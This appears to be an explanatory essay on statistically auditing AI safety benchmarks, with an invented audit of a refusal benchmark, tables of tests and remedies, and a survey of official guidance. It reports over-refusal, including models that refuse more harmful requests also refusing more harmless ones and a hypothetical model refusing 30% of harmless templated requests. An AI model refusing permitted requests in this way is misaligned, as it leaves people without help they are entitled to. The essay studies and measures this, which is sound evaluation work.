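A strong enough probe may simply learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on random labels, where any success must come from the probe rather than the representation. If the probe does well on these too, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend this distinction between what the probe learns and what the representation encodes, though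 they also find that the rival methods for choosing probes largely agree in practice.

For evaluation sets, how serious the objection is depends on the test. In a test for symmetry, no classifier can beat chance on new items if the null hypothesis is true, so using a stronger one can only help, provided there is enough data to train it. A partial-input probe, however, may infer the missing part of the item, as reasoning models often did when Balepur and colleagues gave them only the answer options. The objection is strongest for a probe given the whole item, which can succeed by doing the benchmark's task.

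Filtering out whatever a strong probe can solve has the same problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a fully capable filter would leave only items with no usable signal. Weaker filters, however, can miss cues. SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible next sentence, used wrong answers selected to fool several simple classifiers. Early models scored 59%, and BERT, a larger language model, later scored 86%. That score alone can't show whether BERT understood the sentences better or found cues that the filters had missed.

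## How could auditors of safety benchmarks use these tests?

Benchmark designers rarely run tests like these, so an auditor usually has to start from scratch. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 39% relied on convenience sampling, with 12.3% taking items only from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% doing so in part. The 27% figure quoted in later surveys leaves out the papers that relied on such datasets entirely. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set.

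Items chosen for convenience can share regularities. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from its questions can't show how a model handles awkward numbers.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 79% of them, the main or only result is a pass rate, typically without a confidence interval. Only 34% state which risks they leave out.

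Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The correlation between two refusal benchmarks' rankings of the models was often close to zero or negative, and the same was true of bias benchmarks. A good score on one refusal benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a good score on another. A shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. The weak agreement doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is faulty, because "refusal" may cover several different behaviors.

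### Checking the scoring first

A strange score may come from the software that runs the benchmark, so an auditor should check it before suspecting the items. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that a single setting could change a score by more than 80 percentage points. One benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so its answers came out empty. Letting the model finish, and ignoring its reasoning when extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

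The same fault could raise the score on a refusal benchmark if the scorer counts every answer without harmful content, including an empty one, as a refusal.

Auditors should ask for the model's stored answers as well as its scores. They can then apply a different scorer to the same answers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim, including the users, requests and settings it covers.
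2. List what the claim assumes about the items.
3. Choose one test for each assumption.
4. Fix the largest tolerable departure, the number of items and the analysis for each test.
5. Run the tests on data that the benchmark's designer did not use for tuning.
6. Decide on a remedy for each failure.
7. Publish the claim, the tests and all the results together.

Auditors have to complete step 4 before they see any results, because an auditor who has already seen a four-point difference can too easily decide that four points is small. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, describes this kind of preregistration as best practice in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

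Step 5 matters because a designer can tune a benchmark to pass a particular test. If the designer has removed items until a six-feature classifier fails, the auditor learns nothing by running that classifier again and needs other features or new items.

Evaluators can also tune too closely to a benchmark when they adjust their own prompts and settings. The Network's guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for such adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score. A random split of the items isn't enough when they come from templates. If an evaluator set aside a random quarter of 500 prompts from 50 templates, about 47 of the templates would have prompts on both sides. Splitting by whole templates solves this but leaves only 10 to 15 templates for the final score, too few for a reliable clustered standard error. An evaluator who doesn't need to adjust anything should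 use all the items for the score.

The table matches the parts of a typical safety claim with tests from earlier sections.

| Part of the claim | Null hypothesis | Test | Access needed | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate holds for similar prompts | Results are unrelated to the template | Shuffle the template labels | Each prompt's result and template | Widen the error bar, write new templates |
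| It holds however users word a request | A request is equally likely to fail in either wording | Compare wordings in pairs | Model outputs | Add paired variants |
| The model reacts to the harm, not the template | It refuses harmless requests equally often inside and outside the templates | Compare harmless requests in pairs | Model outputs | Balance with harmless requests |
| Only the intended content reveals the answer (for labeled or multiple-choice items) | Words, length and position don't predict the label | Single-word test, chi-square test, partial-input probe | Items and labels | Randomize positions, balance, prune |
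| The model has not met the items | The published order is no more likely than a shuffled one | Order test | Likelihoods | Use hidden items |
| The model has not met the items | Public and hidden items from one pool get the same score | Compare the two scores | Model outputs and hidden items | Use hidden items |
| The items resemble real use | Items and real requests come from one distribution | Classifier two-sample test | Items and logs of real use | Reweight, collect new items, narrow the claim |

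Anyone with a benchmark's items can look for telltale words and near-copies. Tests that use a model's outputs also need a budget for querying it. Likelihoods are available for open-weight models, but for most commercial models only the developer has them. Logs of real use are the hardest to get because they contain users' private conversations.

An auditor who has outputs from many models can also check whether a benchmark measures what it is named for. Desai and colleagues do this by comparing the benchmark's ranking of models with the rankings from other benchmarks. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, gave a ranking closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. The full study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end GPUs, but the team released its data, so the designer of a new benchmark only has to run it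 on some of the same models.

### An invented audit

Suppose a company reports that its model refused 475 of 500 harmful prompts, ten from each of 50 templates. The company claims that the model "refuses 95% of harmful requests, however users word them", with an error bar from 93% to 97%. An auditor decides in advance to tolerate differences of up to three percentage points.

The auditor reads all 500 answers and agrees with every score. But as in the earlier 500-prompt example, the 25 failures come from only five templates, so the clustered error bar runs from 91% to 99%.

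Next, the auditor rewrites every prompt as a casual question and checks that it still asks for the same thing. The model now refuses 440 prompts, or 88%. It fails to refuse 40 requests only in the new wording and five only in the old one. Under McNemar's test, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 13 million if the wording had no effect. But the test treats prompts from one template as independent, so the auditor analyzes the change in each template instead. The number of failures rises by three in eight templates and by four in another four, and it falls by three in one template and by two in another. These changes give a seven-point drop in the refusal rate, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 10.7 points. The drop is too large to tolerate because the whole interval lies above the three-point margin. Repeating the original wording changes only three outcomes, so random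 variation between runs can't explain the drop.

A model can also get a high refusal score by being too cautious. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The auditor writes 200 harmless requests, four per template, and gives each one to the model twice, once in its template and once in ordinary wording. The model refuses 60 of them in the templates and eight in ordinary wording. The templates therefore trigger refusals, and they may account for some of the 95%.

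To check for contamination, the auditor needs hidden prompts, because the company doesn't disclose likelihoods. The benchmark's designers wrote 100 templates and published a random half. On 500 prompts from the unpublished half, the model refuses 92%. If the standard error is 2.5 points for the hidden prompts and 2.1 for the public ones, the 90% interval for the three-point gap between them runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points, which neither shows contamination nor rules it out. The auditor could have predicted this inconclusive result, since detecting a gap of that size 80% of the time would take about 470 templates in each half.

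Finally, the company lets the auditor compare the prompts with 500 real requests that its filters flagged as harmful. A classifier tells the two kinds apart 96% of the time, even for templates it didn't train on. At that accuracy, the refusal rates on the two kinds could differ by 92 points or more, so the auditor can infer almost nothing about real requests from the benchmark score. The sample also leaves out any harmful requests that the filters missed.

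| After this step | What the auditor can sign |
|---|---|
| The company's report | Nothing yet. The company's claim is "The model refuses 95% of harmful requests (93% to 97%), however users word them." |
| Template test | "The model refuses 95% of harmful requests written in templates like these (91% to 99%)." |
| Wording test | The same, plus "It refuses 88% of them when they are casual questions (83% to 93%)." |
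| Harmless requests | The same, plus "It also refuses 30% of harmless requests in these templates, compared with 4% in ordinary wording." |
| Hidden prompts | The same, plus "We could not determine whether earlier exposure to the prompts raised the score." |
| Real requests | The same, plus "The prompts differ clearly from real requests, so these rates do not predict how often the model refuses real users." |

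A test can also let the auditor make a stronger statement. If the interval for the drop had run from −1 to 2 points, the auditor could have signed that the model's refusal rates for the two wordings differ by at most three points.

### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedies change only the report. An auditor who has the result for each prompt can adjust the error bar without collecting more data, but this can't correct a biased score.

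Narrowing the claim also takes no extra work, and it can make the error bar smaller. Keller and colleagues note that the usual error bar is too wide for a claim about a fixed set of questions, because it allows for those questions having been chosen by chance. If the company claims only that its model refused 475 of these 500 prompts, the main remaining uncertainty is variation between runs. But hardly anyone needs to know about these 500 prompts in particular.

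Randomizing takes very little work if the designer does it before release. It works for features that the designer can set without changing an item, such as the position of the correct option or the order of items in the file. The designer can't randomize wording in the same way.

Balancing can mean adding items or giving existing ones different weights. Yu and colleagues propose weighting each kind of harmful request by how common it is in real conversations:

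calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful requests, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hateful requests. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in the conversation data. The calibrated failure frequencies are therefore about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hateful requests, a sixfold difference. This calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which the invented audit could not establish.

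Pruning makes a set smaller and can change its mix of topics, as it did for VSI-Bench and TruthfulQA. In a refusal benchmark, it can also hide failures. If the designers of the invented benchmark removed the five templates with clustered failures, the model's score would rise to 100%. Any rule for removing prompts should therefore use only the prompts, not the results of the model under evaluation.

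Paired variants reveal the most about wording, but they take the most work. Writing four variants of each of 500 prompts adds 2,000 prompts, and someone has to check that each one is still the same request. The variants also add little to the effective sample size, so they can't replace new templates.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) cataloged 195 safety benchmarks and classed the code repositories of 137 as stale. If nobody maintains a benchmark, an auditor can adjust the error bars, narrow the claim or publish a corrected version under a new name.

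### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance on evaluation is voluntary, and it is more specific about error bars than about regularities in the items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft recognizes two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the selection of test items, and warns that an analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format. The draft also recommends that evaluators consider publishing the result for each item, which an outsider needs for the template test. The Princeton researchers want the guide to go further and recommend several runs of each task and systematic rewording.

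NIST's separate report on statistics, by Keller and colleagues, urges evaluators to disclose their assumptions and to state whether a score describes a fixed set of questions or a wider population. It offers a type of statistical model for estimating performance on the wider population, but doesn't require evaluators to use it.

The Network's July 2026 guidance covers more of the table. It recommends diverse items, power analysis, error bars, attention to contamination, and reporting when a model mentions being tested. But it excludes refusal testing and any evaluation of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't formally apply to the invented benchmark, though much of the advice would still be useful.

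The same guidance recommends Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute that runs evaluations and logs the results, and the institute's protocol for adjusting prompts without using the final evaluation items. Complete logs make the template test and re-scoring possible, but the evaluator still has to choose to do them.

Another official approach is to hide the test items. NIST is launching the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, in which data owners submit datasets that nobody else can see and developers volunteer models for testing. Its first three tasks involve analyzing images. MLCommons also hides AILuminate's official prompts. An auditor with access to them could run the contamination test from the invented audit on a much larger scale. Hiding the items makes contamination less likely, but it doesn't prevent repeated templates or unrealistic wording.

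The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. According to the Network's guidance, the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results from test conditions carry over to the real world, so the comparisons with reworded prompts and real requests are both directly relevant to it. These three requirements are properties of an evaluation, not particular tests, so a developer could try to demonstrate them in other ways.

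### Objections

One objection is that the tests take too much work. The invented audit needs about 2,400 model answers, which would take a person 40 hours to read at one minute each. That is modest for a company, though perhaps not for a volunteer. The Network leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should do first. The template test is a good candidate because it reuses existing results and already doubles the width of the error bar in this audit. Writing 470 templates for each half of the contamination test would take far more work, and many auditors will have to leave the contamination question unanswered.

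Outsiders can't test a benchmark's items for regularities if the items are secret, but publishing them would let developers train on them. The designer can instead give the items to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor can publish the number of templates, the effective sample size and the test results without revealing the prompts. Readers then have to trust the auditor, but they can check part of the work if the designer also releases a random sample of the prompts and stops using those for official scores.

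Designers may also learn to pass the audit. *EvalSafetyGap* connects many evaluation failures to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Designing for the test is sometimes harmless, since a designer who removes a length cue to pass has still removed it. But other cues may remain, or the designer may pass by using a set too small for the test to find anything. Auditors can keep some of the features they test secret until the designer has finalized the items. They can also remove the advantage of a small set by requiring evidence that a departure lies within a margin, instead of accepting a non-significant result.

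The most serious objection is that people may take "audited" to mean "safe". According to Yu and colleagues, 81% of safety benchmarks cover only risks that their designers had already defined. No test of 500 prompts can show how a model handles a danger that none of them mentions. Publishing the full signed statement makes this misreading less likely, but a company can still quote only the first sentence. Auditors could allow a company to use their name only if it quotes the whole statement.
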